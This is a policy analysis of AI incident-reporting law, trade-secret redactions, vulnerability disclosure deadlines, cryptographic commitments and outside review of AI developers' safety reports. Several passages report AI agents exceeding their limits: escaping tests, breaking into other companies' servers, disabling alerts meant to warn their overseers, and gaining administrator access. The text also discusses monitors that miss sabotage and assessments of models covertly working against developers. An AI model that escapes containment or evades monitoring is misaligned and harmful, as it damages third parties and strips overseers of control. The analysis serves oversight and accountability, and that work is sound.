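Suppose a San Francisco developer has signed the European Code and sells its model in Europe. On 1 March 2027 it discovers that an AI agent running on the model has escaped from a test and broken into the servers of a German company that supplies hospitals. The agent copied customer records and disabled the alerts that should have warned the developer's staff. Nobody was hurt. The developer resolves the incident on 1 May.

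In Europe the break-in counts as a serious cybersecurity breach. In California three of the four categories don't apply, because nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth might apply, because the agent evaded the developer's monitoring by disabling the alerts. The developer would also have to conclude that the agent had used deception and that its conduct showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The table assumes the developer reaches both conclusions.

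| Date | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March 2027 | | The AI Office has a first report of the breach |
| 16 March | The Office of Emergency Services has a short report | |
| 3 April | | The AI Office has an update |
| 30 June | | The AI Office has a final report with the cause |
| 1 January 2028 | The legislature and governor receive anonymised totals for the year | |
| 2057 | No release date | The archives may open the reports |

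If the developer decides that the break-in didn't show a greater risk of catastrophe, it files no incident report in California. Officials there might still learn something from its next quarterly summary, if the developer reassessed its internal risks.

A journalist could not use California's public records law to get the report. The AI Office could refuse the same journalist while it was investigating. Afterwards it would need a different reason, such as commercial harm or security, so the journalist would have a better chance by asking again in the autumn. The developer might tell the German supplier about the break-in, but SB 53 does not require it to.

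The Californian half of this example closely follows real events. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Mission Local reported that the law also did not cover unauthorised access by Anthropic's and Meta's systems, or a May incident in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website. A spokesperson for Governor Gavin Newsom replied that the state had designed SB 53 so that it could update the law as threats changed.

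On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026)). The recommendations, released on 18 November, call for wider incident reporting and for independent testing throughout a model's training and use, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Legislators would still have to change the law.

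A lower threshold would bring in many more reports to review. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that California needs enough information on serious incidents and has to decide how to sort the reports it receives. According to the report, the purpose of SB 53 is to produce evidence for later policy. By that standard, the law did poorly in its first summer, because its incident reports did not cover the year's best-known failures.

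### Can trade-secret redactions hollow out the laws?

SB 53 lets a developer redact its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. It doesn't have to send that text to the state, and the law gives no official a specific right to ask for it. After five years, the developer may destroy the unredacted text without ever having published it.

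Hattingh warned about this in September 2025, when SB 53 and similar bills in New York, Illinois and Michigan were still drafts. The definition of a trade secret is broad enough to include training data, research plans, knowledge of what doesn't work, and even the fact that a company is pursuing a particular capability. If a developer invented an efficient way to test for a dangerous skill, and a rival could copy the method from a one-line description, the developer could lawfully redact the whole procedure. Readers then couldn't judge whether the test was any good.

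He also expected companies to claim trade secrecy for passages that wouldn't qualify if a court examined them. A company that wanted to hide an embarrassing result would need only an arguable claim, and the redaction would stand unless somebody could challenge that claim.

SB 53's redaction rule has some reasonable defences. It allows only "necessary" redactions, and a large developer must still summarise its risk assessments and their results. A company that used redactions to mislead readers about catastrophic risk could face a penalty of up to $1 million. Developers also have real secrets, and one that expected to have to reveal them might write a vaguer framework from the start. Hattingh accepts that the law should protect valuable secrets. But the penalty is unlikely to deter a company if the attorney general can't see what is missing, and $1 million is small compared with these firms'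 revenue.

Hattingh proposed two changes. The first would bar a developer from redacting a trade secret that the public needs to know to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks or how the company manages them, although the developer could still redact for security. The second would require the developer to submit its redactions to the attorney general, who could contest them after hearing the company's case. California adopted neither. The European Code partly does what the second change would, since the AI Office can compare the full report with the summary, but it includes no procedure for ordering a company to restore a passage.

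A legislature that waits to add such rules may find them harder to apply. Under the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, the government must pay compensation when it takes private property, and trade secrets can count as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that disclosing a company's pesticide data could be a taking if the company had submitted the data under a government promise of secrecy, but not if it had submitted the data after the law stopped making that promise. Hattingh adds that in 2002 a federal appeals court protected tobacco companies' ingredient lists without any explicit promise, because the law had traditionally let the companies keep them secret.

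The pesticide case also matters for deferred publication. If California decided in 2030 to publish old incident reports, developers could object that the exemption they filed under had no end date. Setting a release date in the law before developers file their reports would avoid most of that problem, because they could not reasonably expect secrecy after that date.

### California's suit against OpenAI

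On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing, violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, and that its unsafe testing was a public nuisance. He wants court-ordered changes, civil penalties and any profits from the alleged misconduct. No court has ruled on the claims.

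The suit has already put information on the public record. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the complaint says OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June, and that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside the company. OpenAI reported the 80 cases itself, and they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta's public statement, quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, could easily give that impression because it calls the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents".

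Filings under SB 53 seem to have played little or no part in California's complaint against OpenAI. The state had already said that the attack fell below the reporting threshold, and press accounts of the complaint don't mention a filing. They trace the figure of 80 to OpenAI's statements to the attorney general. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the attorney general had served the company with an investigative subpoena in September, while IBTimes UK dates the subpoena to October.

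OpenAI may also have sent the Office of Emergency Services summaries of its internal risks that bear on the case. These are the documents most likely to describe dangerous internal testing. SB 53 expressly lets officials pass on incident reports and employees' reports, but it doesn't mention passing on the summaries, and it restricts access to staff with a specific need to know. The attorney general enforces the law and can sue over such testing, so he could probably make a good case for seeing the summaries, but his access to them is less clear than his access to the reports.

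The subpoena apparently did not get Bonta everything he wanted, as his office said that OpenAI had not answered detailed questions about the incidents. In its complaint, the state says it does not know the true extent of the problem because of the company's "lack of transparency", according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI responded that it had published detailed technical and independent reports and would keep sharing information with the attorney general. It also objected that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major laboratory had identified. A coalition of attorneys general from several states had separately demanded information from the company (Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

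If the case continues, both sides can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. Most of what they exchange will stay private unless someone files it with the court or uses it at trial. California judges can seal a filed record only after finding an interest that overrides the public's right of access, a much harder test for a company to meet than SB 53's rule on redactions. But OpenAI could settle before much of the evidence reaches the court file.

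Litigation also gives the public one side's selection of the facts first, and it may discourage companies from volunteering information. A developer that has seen a rival's count of its own failures appear in a complaint will probably answer officials' questions more narrowly. Incident reports required by law would be less affected, provided the law covered the incident.

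## Software flaws found by AI models and fixed disclosure periods

Californian and European law sets no early date for publishing AI developers' confidential reports. However, researchers who find flaws in other people's software often set a date for publishing the details, usually a few months after they report the problem. In 2026 Anthropic did this for thousands of flaws that its Claude models, including Mythos Preview, had found. It also published cryptographic commitments, which are short codes that let anyone check later that the company has not altered its secret reports.

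### Why a fixed date matters

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, whoever finds a software flaw reports it privately to the company or volunteers who maintain the software, gives them time to write a repair, called a patch, and then publishes the details. In the older form of the practice, the maintainers decided when the details would be published. Google's researchers worked this way for more than a decade, according to Google Project Zero (2019), the company's team for finding flaws in widely used software. Many patches took over six months, and some flaws were never fixed.

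Project Zero gave software makers 90 days to patch a flaw. Under its rules as of July 2025, it published the details 30 days after a patch came out, which gave users time to install it. If no patch had come out by day 90, it published the details anyway. A maker could get 14 more days only by committing to release a patch in that time.

A fixed disclosure deadline gives a software maker a stronger reason to repair a flaw promptly. If it misses the deadline, its customers will learn that it left them exposed, and attackers will get the details too. If the maker could choose the date, it could put off an expensive repair without the public learning of the flaw. A fixed deadline also means the finder doesn't have to judge whether the maker's reasons for delay are honest.

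Between February 2015 and July 2025, makers patched 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 within the extension. Project Zero published the other 60 without a patch. It made only 10 exceptions in its history, including 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in computer processors. These are Google's own figures, and they don't show how fast the same companies would have moved without a deadline. But the contrast with the earlier decade is large, and one maker's response became 40 per cent faster over seven years.

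Publishing a flaw before it is fixed can help attackers. Project Zero argued that turning one of its reports into a practical attack took considerable work, and that anyone able to do it could find other flaws anyway. AI has weakened this argument. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, reported that the model could turn public notices of patched flaws into working attacks without human help, much faster and more cheaply than a skilled researcher could.

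AI has also made waiting more dangerous, because another model may find the same flaw before the deadline. Project Zero and Anthropic have concluded that this is the bigger problem. According to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, Project Zero will cut its deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 days in January 2028.

In July 2025 Project Zero also began testing a partial release (Willis, 2025). Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team publishes the names of the maker and the product, the date of the report and the disclosure deadline, but no details of the flaw. The public then knows that Project Zero is withholding something and when it will come out. The public terms of CAISI's testing agreements do not provide for announcing that information is being withheld or when it will be released.

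OpenAI's June 2025 policy, *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, leaves disclosure timelines open-ended by default. This allows time for complicated repairs but puts no pressure on vendors that are slow to fix flaws.

### What Anthropic found and reported

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it claimed the model had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Carlini and colleagues could describe very few of them because maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 per cent.

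Anthropic has since put running totals on a public dashboard. The table gives the totals for 2 November 2026. They cover all Claude models, so they don't show how many flaws Mythos Preview found.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---:|
| Possible flaws that the models identified | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
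| Reported to maintainers directly, without that review | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to the maintainers of 680 open-source projects, and about 12 per cent of the findings had been patched. Some of the unpatched findings were probably false alarms, since nobody outside the company had checked those it reported directly, and some were recent.

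Far fewer findings had become public. The dashboard lists 95 published records in the CVE catalogue, the standard public list of software flaws, a few of which describe the same finding. Another 135 catalogue numbers belonged to findings whose records were not yet public. Some findings appear only in a separate database run by the software host GitHub.

The deadline for these reports was 90 days. On 16 November Anthropic announced shorter deadlines, set out in its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to publish after 30 days if they are critical or high in severity and after 45 days otherwise, or when a patch comes out if that is sooner. It will generally wait 30 days after a patch before giving full technical details. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days. If attackers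 are already using the flaw, the target is seven days, with a possible seven more.

Anthropic also allows itself to depart from these dates for a "compelling security-related reason" or in extenuating circumstances. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that the November announcement gave maintainers 30 extra days for serious flaws that had passed the 90-day deadline. Anthropic must therefore have let some deadlines expire without publishing. IT之家's *AI 找漏洞太快* adds that Anthropic will start publishing the overdue reports of flaws that remain unpatched on 1 January.

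A deadline is much less effective if maintainers expect the finder to waive it, but there was a good reason for leniency here. Volunteers who suddenly receive dozens of reports may not have time to deal with them, whereas a large software company may be slow by choice. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins made a similar point in ITPro about Project Zero's new deadlines, warning that maintainers will "burn out and give up". Anthropic tries to reduce the load by suggesting patches and agreeing a pace with each project, which will probably help volunteers more than a shorter deadline would.

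The new deadlines also make severity ratings more important. The security company VulnCheck complained in June that Anthropic published ratings without the measurements behind them. The dashboard now compares Claude's ratings with those of the outside firms for 1,868 findings. The ratings matched exactly for 88 per cent, and only about 5 per cent of the findings would have moved from one deadline to the other. Anthropic generally defers to the maintainer when they disagree, and the maintainer has an interest in the longer period.

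A bigger gap is that the disclosure period starts only when Anthropic sends a report, so a flaw has no publication date until somebody reports it. The outside firms had confirmed over 4,000 more findings than had gone to maintainers after review. Some were duplicates, but Anthropic acknowledges that many real flaws remain unreported because it and the firms lack capacity.

Most of the flaws that Anthropic's models have found are not on the dashboard. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview so that they could secure important software. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that these partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reports that in May Anthropic loosened the confidentiality terms in their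 agreements so that they could share findings with other companies, governments and the public. The change did not set a deadline for sharing, and each partner can follow its own policy.

### How a cryptographic commitment works

In April Anthropic asked readers to believe claims about flaws that it could not describe. Carlini and colleagues therefore published commitments to some of the hidden documents and promised to release each one within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the affected party. By 2 November the dashboard listed 7,349 commitments, including some for flaws that the maintainers had not yet heard about.

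A developer may want to keep a test score secret until its model goes on sale, and then prove that it has not changed the score.

1. It writes the document: "Model K solved 37 of 50 tasks."
2. It adds a long random value, such as 32 characters from a random number generator.
3. It puts the document and the random value together through a hash function, a public formula that turns any text into a code of fixed length. Anthropic's dashboard uses one called SHA-3-512, which produces 128 characters. Say that the code begins with 4be1 (an invented value).
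4. It publishes the code and keeps the document and the random value secret.
5. Months later, it publishes the document and the random value. Anyone can put them through the same function and check that the result matches the code.

If the developer had changed 37 to 47 in the meantime, the code would be completely different. Nobody knows a practical way to write a second document that produces the same code. Without the random value, a rival could work out the score by hashing the sentence with each of the 51 possible scores and seeing which one matched.

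Anthropic's *About this dashboard* lists what goes into each hash, and the list does not include a random value. This probably matters little for a long technical report, because nobody could guess its exact wording, but it would matter a great deal for a single test score, which someone could guess and check against the hash.

A matching hash proves that the released document is the one the developer committed to, and that it existed when the developer published the hash. The second point requires a reliable record of the publication date. The commitment dates on Anthropic's ledger come from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed the hash. A copy of the ledger page that an outsider saved at the time would be better evidence.

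A match does not prove that the document is true, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the files behind their commitments could even be empty. A match also does not prove that the developer committed to everything. A company could leave out its worst result, or commit to both a good score and a bad one and reveal only the good score. Anthropic never removes a hash from its ledger, which makes the second trick harder because readers can see how many commitments remain unopened. But if Anthropic withdraws an entry before publication, the ledger shows only the hash and the date, and readers have to trust that there was a good reason.

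A commitment also can't force anyone to release the document. If the developer changes its mind or loses the random value, the public learns nothing from the code. A commitment is therefore useful alongside a release date but can't replace one.

### GOLD EAGLE and the law on sharing threats

Anthropic sends its reports to the software's maintainers. Executive Order 14409 added a route through the government. Section 2(d), in the text published by the White House, gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators, after consulting the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director. Its job is to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them, decide which to fix first and distribute the patches. The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse in July as GOLD EAGLE.

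The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reported that the clearinghouse was already operating. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) says that submissions to it are voluntary and that it is separate from the framework for early government access to AI models under section 3 of the order.

A clearinghouse could be very useful when several companies' models are scanning the same code, because it could merge duplicate reports so that a volunteer receives one instead of five. Duplication is a problem even within one company. Anthropic had to lower its totals in November after finding that many of its reports described the same flaws.

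The rules are much less clear. Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches GOLD EAGLE AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) noted that the announcement did not explain how companies would join or which information-sharing protocols would apply. Section 2(d) of the order mentions distributing patches, so *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security research, was slightly unfair to object that the order does not address how flaws found by machines will reach defenders. But the section sets no period for repair and no date for publication, so a flaw without a patch could stay in the clearinghouse indefinitely.

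Companies that share flaws with the government rely on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It protects them from lawsuits over sharing information about cyber threats and software vulnerabilities if they follow its procedures, which include removing irrelevant personal details. It also exempts what they share from FOIA and state public-records laws. Sharing does not waive a company's trade secret protection, and regulators generally can't use the information to punish the company's lawful activities. Agencies may use the information only for purposes listed in the law, mainly cybersecurity and certain serious crimes.

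To be protected from lawsuits under the Act, a company generally has to send its information to the government through a system run by the Department of Homeland Security. GOLD EAGLE sits in the Treasury, so companies need to know which route qualifies for protection. The Act covers only threats to computer systems, so it would protect a report on a software flaw and perhaps one on a jailbreak, but probably not a test showing that a model can help design a biological virus.

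Congress has extended the Act only for short periods. It lapsed for about six weeks in the autumn of 2025, and K&L Gates noted in July 2026 that its main protections ran only until 30 September. The government cited the Act in October to withhold the section 3 framework, but that doesn't show that Congress had renewed it, because information shared before a lapse stays protected. A company deciding whether to report a new flaw needs to know that the Act is in force that day. GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* reported that the clearinghouse's success depends on whether companies trust it enough to share, and the Act's repeated expirations do not help build that trust.

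### When the government also wants to use the flaw

Companies have another reason to be cautious: a government that learns of an unpatched flaw can help repair it, or keep it secret and use it to break into foreign computers. The NSA does both. It is part of the Department of War, which *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a law firm's note, lists as one of GOLD EAGLE's three managers.

The best-known case shows how keeping a software flaw secret can cause harm. The NSA reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years before it warned the company in early 2017, after someone had stolen the agency's hacking tools. Microsoft released a patch in March. In May, criminals used one of the stolen tools, which exploited the flaw, to spread the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals that had not installed the patch.

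The United States decides such cases through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published in November 2017. An agency that learns of a flaw unknown to the public submits it to a board with members from intelligence, military and civilian departments, including the Treasury and Commerce. The board weighs how many people use the software, how likely others are to find the flaw, how valuable it is for spying or law enforcement, and how disclosure would affect American companies and allies. If the members can't agree, they vote, and an agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council. When the board decides to disclose a flaw, the government normally tells the software's maker within seven working days.

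When the board decides to keep a flaw secret, it reconsiders the decision every year but sets no final date for disclosure, much like a secrecy order on a patent. The NSA runs the board's secretariat. Flaws the government received under a confidentiality agreement with a partner can fall outside the normal procedure. The public can check very little of this. In a report released in 2025, the government said it had disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal 2023, but it did not say how many it had kept secret.

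The process also exempts flaws that security researchers report and that are meant for prompt disclosure. A flaw that a company sends to GOLD EAGLE for repair would probably be exempt, so the board would not vote on whether to keep it secret. However, the exemption doesn't stop an intelligence agency from using the flaw before the patch arrives. Flaws that the clearinghouse finds through its own scanning are more likely to go to the board.

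Project Zero avoids most of these problems because, by default, it refuses to share its reports with third parties. It found that wider sharing before publication led to leaks and slower patches. A company that wants the clearinghouse's help can still protect itself by keeping its own publication deadline. If it tells the software's maker directly and publishes after 90 days whatever happens, any agency that wants to exploit the flaw has at most 90 days before it becomes public.

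### Extending the method to dangerous capabilities

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, June 2024) proposed a similar system for the abilities of AI models. A dual-use capability is one that can serve both attack and defence, such as finding software flaws or designing biological agents. Developers, outside researchers and others who found evidence of one would report it to a coordinator in the US government. The coordinator would pass important reports to "defenders", meaning agencies and companies able to respond, and give them as much time as possible before the public learned of the capability.

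The proposal works best for hacking, because defenders can use the same capability to find and repair flaws before attackers do. Project Glasswing was a private version of this. Nearly seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, maintainers had patched about an eighth of the flaws that Anthropic itself had reported. That pace suggests that a 30-day head start, the most that section 3 offers the government, would cover only the most urgent repairs.

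Fixed disclosure periods are harder to set for biological risks than for software flaws, because no single repair would show that publication had become safe. If a model can help someone design a dangerous virus, its developer can add safeguards or delay the release, but neither removes the danger once other developers build similar models or someone publishes the weights. Vaccines and better screening of DNA orders can take years. O'Brien and colleagues describe an example in which an openly available biological design tool improves and governments track its progress while gradually developing countermeasures.

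The incentives also differ. Someone who finds a software flaw can put pressure on the software's maker because the two are usually separate and publication embarrasses the maker. The developer of an AI model is often the first to discover what it can do, so the same company would have to report the problem, fix it and decide when to publish. An outside tester could threaten to publish, but releasing a method for making a weapon would harm the public more than the developer. A government coordinator could set the deadline instead, but it would face the same conflict of interest as GOLD EAGLE.

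People would also need to know what to report, and many of the experts whom O'Brien and colleagues interviewed thought that existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. With vague definitions, companies afraid of liability could flood the coordinator with trivial reports, while others could stay silent because they doubted that the law would protect them. The proposal also aimed to build on a mandatory reporting system under President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

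A fixed date can still work for part of the information. Project Zero announces that a flaw exists long before it explains the flaw. By a set date, a coordinator could likewise publish that a model had crossed a danger threshold and what its developer had done about it. Whether to publish the test transcripts and methods would need a separate decision, and some should probably never be published. O'Brien and colleagues' proposal would be most useful if it separated the two kinds of information, because the public could then hold the developer to a deadline without receiving any harmful instructions in the transcripts and methods.

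## Redacted safety reports and independent checks on what was removed

A cryptographic commitment can show that a company has not altered a secret document, but not whether the company had good reasons for keeping it secret. In 2025 and 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, read unredacted versions of Anthropic safety reports and published its assessment of the redactions. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed that another testing group, Apollo Research, could comment publicly on redactions to Apollo's own reports.

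### How the check works

A reviewer who has promised confidentiality reads both the full report and the public version, then publishes a statement on whether the developer's reasons for the cuts are sound and whether the remaining text gives a fair picture. McCaslin and colleagues proposed a similar check for reports on tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities.

A justified redaction can still mislead readers. Suppose a developer reports that its monitoring caught 95 per cent of staged sabotage attempts, but removes a sentence describing the kind it missed because an attacker could use it. If that kind is the most damaging, the 95 per cent figure will reassure readers more than it should. The reviewer could warn them of this without describing the attack.

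Governments could use the same procedure. California's legislature, for example, could require an auditor to read the unredacted versions of developers' safety documents and publish a statement on what was removed. This wouldn't release any of the withheld text, but the public would get the auditor's assessment right away, even if the full text had to stay secret for years. The public would have to trust that assessment, so the value of the check depends heavily on who the auditor is and what they are allowed to say.

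### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's risk reports explain why it considers the danger from its models acceptable. In the first one that METR reviewed, in October 2025, Anthropic argued that its models did not pose a significant risk of acting on their own in ways that would later contribute to a catastrophe. METR (2025) received drafts with and without redactions and asked for more evidence, and both the report and the review went through several revisions. According to METR (2025), the evidence included a critique by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, written answers and interviews with key employees. METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the risk and called the openness about redactions a major improvement in how developers deal with outside reviewers.

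METR repeated the exercise for Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February 2026. Anthropic again supplied the unredacted text and answered more than two dozen questions. The public version lacked five passages, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). METR (2026) judged the cuts on four criteria, including their general nature and extent and whether it agreed with the reasons Anthropic gave publicly. It also tried to mark where its conclusions drew on evidence the public could not see, which helps readers see which conclusions they have to take on trust.

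A reviewer can vouch only for the version it read. METR reviewed the Opus 4.6 report twice, once for the February text and once for a revision dated 3 March, and each review has an appendix on how the two reviews differ. METR (2026) promised another review if Anthropic's updated public version contained changes that materially affected METR's opinion. It made the same promise in May after reviewing a section of another Anthropic report, on the risk of catastrophe from models that automate research and development. If Anthropic published a hash of the full text alongside each review, readers could later check which version METR had approved.

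Some of Anthropic's reports have no outside reviewer. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report*, in his newsletter thezvi (2026), that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects members of Anthropic's board, could have requested an external review of the August 2026 risk report but had not done so.

Anthropic has also had its own model review a risk report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company gave an instance of Mythos 5 access to internal documents, its codebase and Slack channels. A model can read far more of this material than a visiting researcher. But Anthropic trained the model and sells it, so the model's review can't replace an independent one.

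### The terms of METR's Hugging Face investigation

METR investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face and wrote the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI made the redactions. Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, was on contract from Redwood Research, another AI safety group.

The researchers were originally due to spend two days at OpenAI's premises at the end of July. In their first report, they raised questions about how OpenAI had assembled the data, and OpenAI invited them back for two more days. They noted gaps in their second report, so OpenAI invited them again and supplied a fuller set of records. In all, they spent six days on site and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of the AI agents' actions and reasoning. They did not see OpenAI's own report on the attack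 before it was published, and checking its claims was outside their remit.

OpenAI agreed at the outset that the researchers could describe the scope and terms of their work in general, but it could remove any other non-public information. The two sides then looked for wording to tell readers where OpenAI had removed information. A statement at the top of the report says that, except where noted, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions".

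Readers can see many of the cuts in the text. The team's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 snippets of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property, so the researchers paraphrased some of the others in curly brackets. OpenAI also had some figures removed for the same reason. The terms set no date for releasing the removed material.

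These terms were better than those of an earlier METR project with several developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that METR did not design the project to provide robust accountability. A company could withdraw without the public finding out if it had not yet approved any of its non-public information for the report. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Companies removed several interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not think every such removal needed a note.

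### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

On 16 November 2026, the day California sued OpenAI, the company announced agreements with four outside groups whose researchers would work inside it. The table lists the main terms, most of them from OpenAI's announcement as quoted by thezvi.

| Assessor | What it examines | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
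| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for good results) | A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended | Six weeks; no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

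Transluce and OpenAI also intend to hold a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. It would cover how test results influence decisions to release a model.

Apollo has disclosed the most about its publication rights. One of its reports will cover whether training rewards subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine controls on itself or its successors. The other will cover testing, internal use and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind subversion. Each will list the questions Apollo could not assess.

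OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. This rule is easier to enforce than the similar ban in President Obama's order on classification, because Apollo will have read the removed passage and may tell readers how the removal affects the conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

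Under a separate rule, Apollo can publish what OpenAI's employees tell its assessors only if OpenAI formally confirms it (the agreement calls this attestation) or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that staff switched off a monitoring system for a week during training. Apollo could report this if OpenAI confirmed it or if Apollo found the gap in the logs. Otherwise, Apollo could say only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, and explain how that limited its conclusions. The rule prevents Apollo from publishing one employee's mistake as fact, but it also gives OpenAI considerable control over what Apollo can report about events that left no written record.

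Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) confirms the size of the team, the four months and the right to explain the limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists protocols for attestation, dispute resolution and "responsible disclosure periods". "Responsible disclosure" is a term from software security, so some findings may be published late.

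The redaction rule doesn't help with evidence that Apollo never receives. OpenAI may withhold material from Apollo because sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI agreed not to hide data merely because it is unfavourable. But Apollo would find that promise much harder to enforce than the redaction rule, because it can't compare what it received with what OpenAI withheld.

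### Who receives findings under the White House Accord

OpenAI presented the assessments as support for its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary accord in September. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no new legal requirements.

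The Accord has four layers. Each company monitors its models during training and use, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. The company also works with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as printed in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). An independent committee of the company's board receives the auditor's reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

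The auditor's findings therefore go to the company's own directors. Under the four layers, they don't go to the government or the public, although the company isn't barred from publishing them. The Accord also doesn't provide for a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, and the companies plan to meet regularly to set standards themselves. A board committee can order repairs, which outside readers can't do, but if it decides that a serious finding can wait, the company doesn't have to tell anyone outside.

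OpenAI went further than the Accord by agreeing to public reports. The announced terms don't give any government agency a copy of the unredacted reports.

### Did OpenAI keep its promise on access?

In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Critics say the November agreements fall well short of that. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objected that the assessors had narrow scopes and couldn't read OpenAI's internal Slack. Apollo may hold substantive conversations only with employees OpenAI has approved, and must involve OpenAI first if anyone else approaches its team.

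That restriction could discourage the employees who have the most to report from speaking. Three former OpenAI safety researchers, who had been closely involved with METR's Hugging Face investigation, argued that the structure makes it easy for the company to hide things. According to thezvi, OpenAI had recently dismissed them, ostensibly for improperly sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they might well make current employees hesitate to speak to an assessor.

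METR had proposed a much broader survey of misbehaviour in October, ideally with the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the question. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive". Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) also objected that each assessor had different terms and that OpenAI had the final say on much of what they could investigate. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the footnote and the assessors' announcements support the article's main points.

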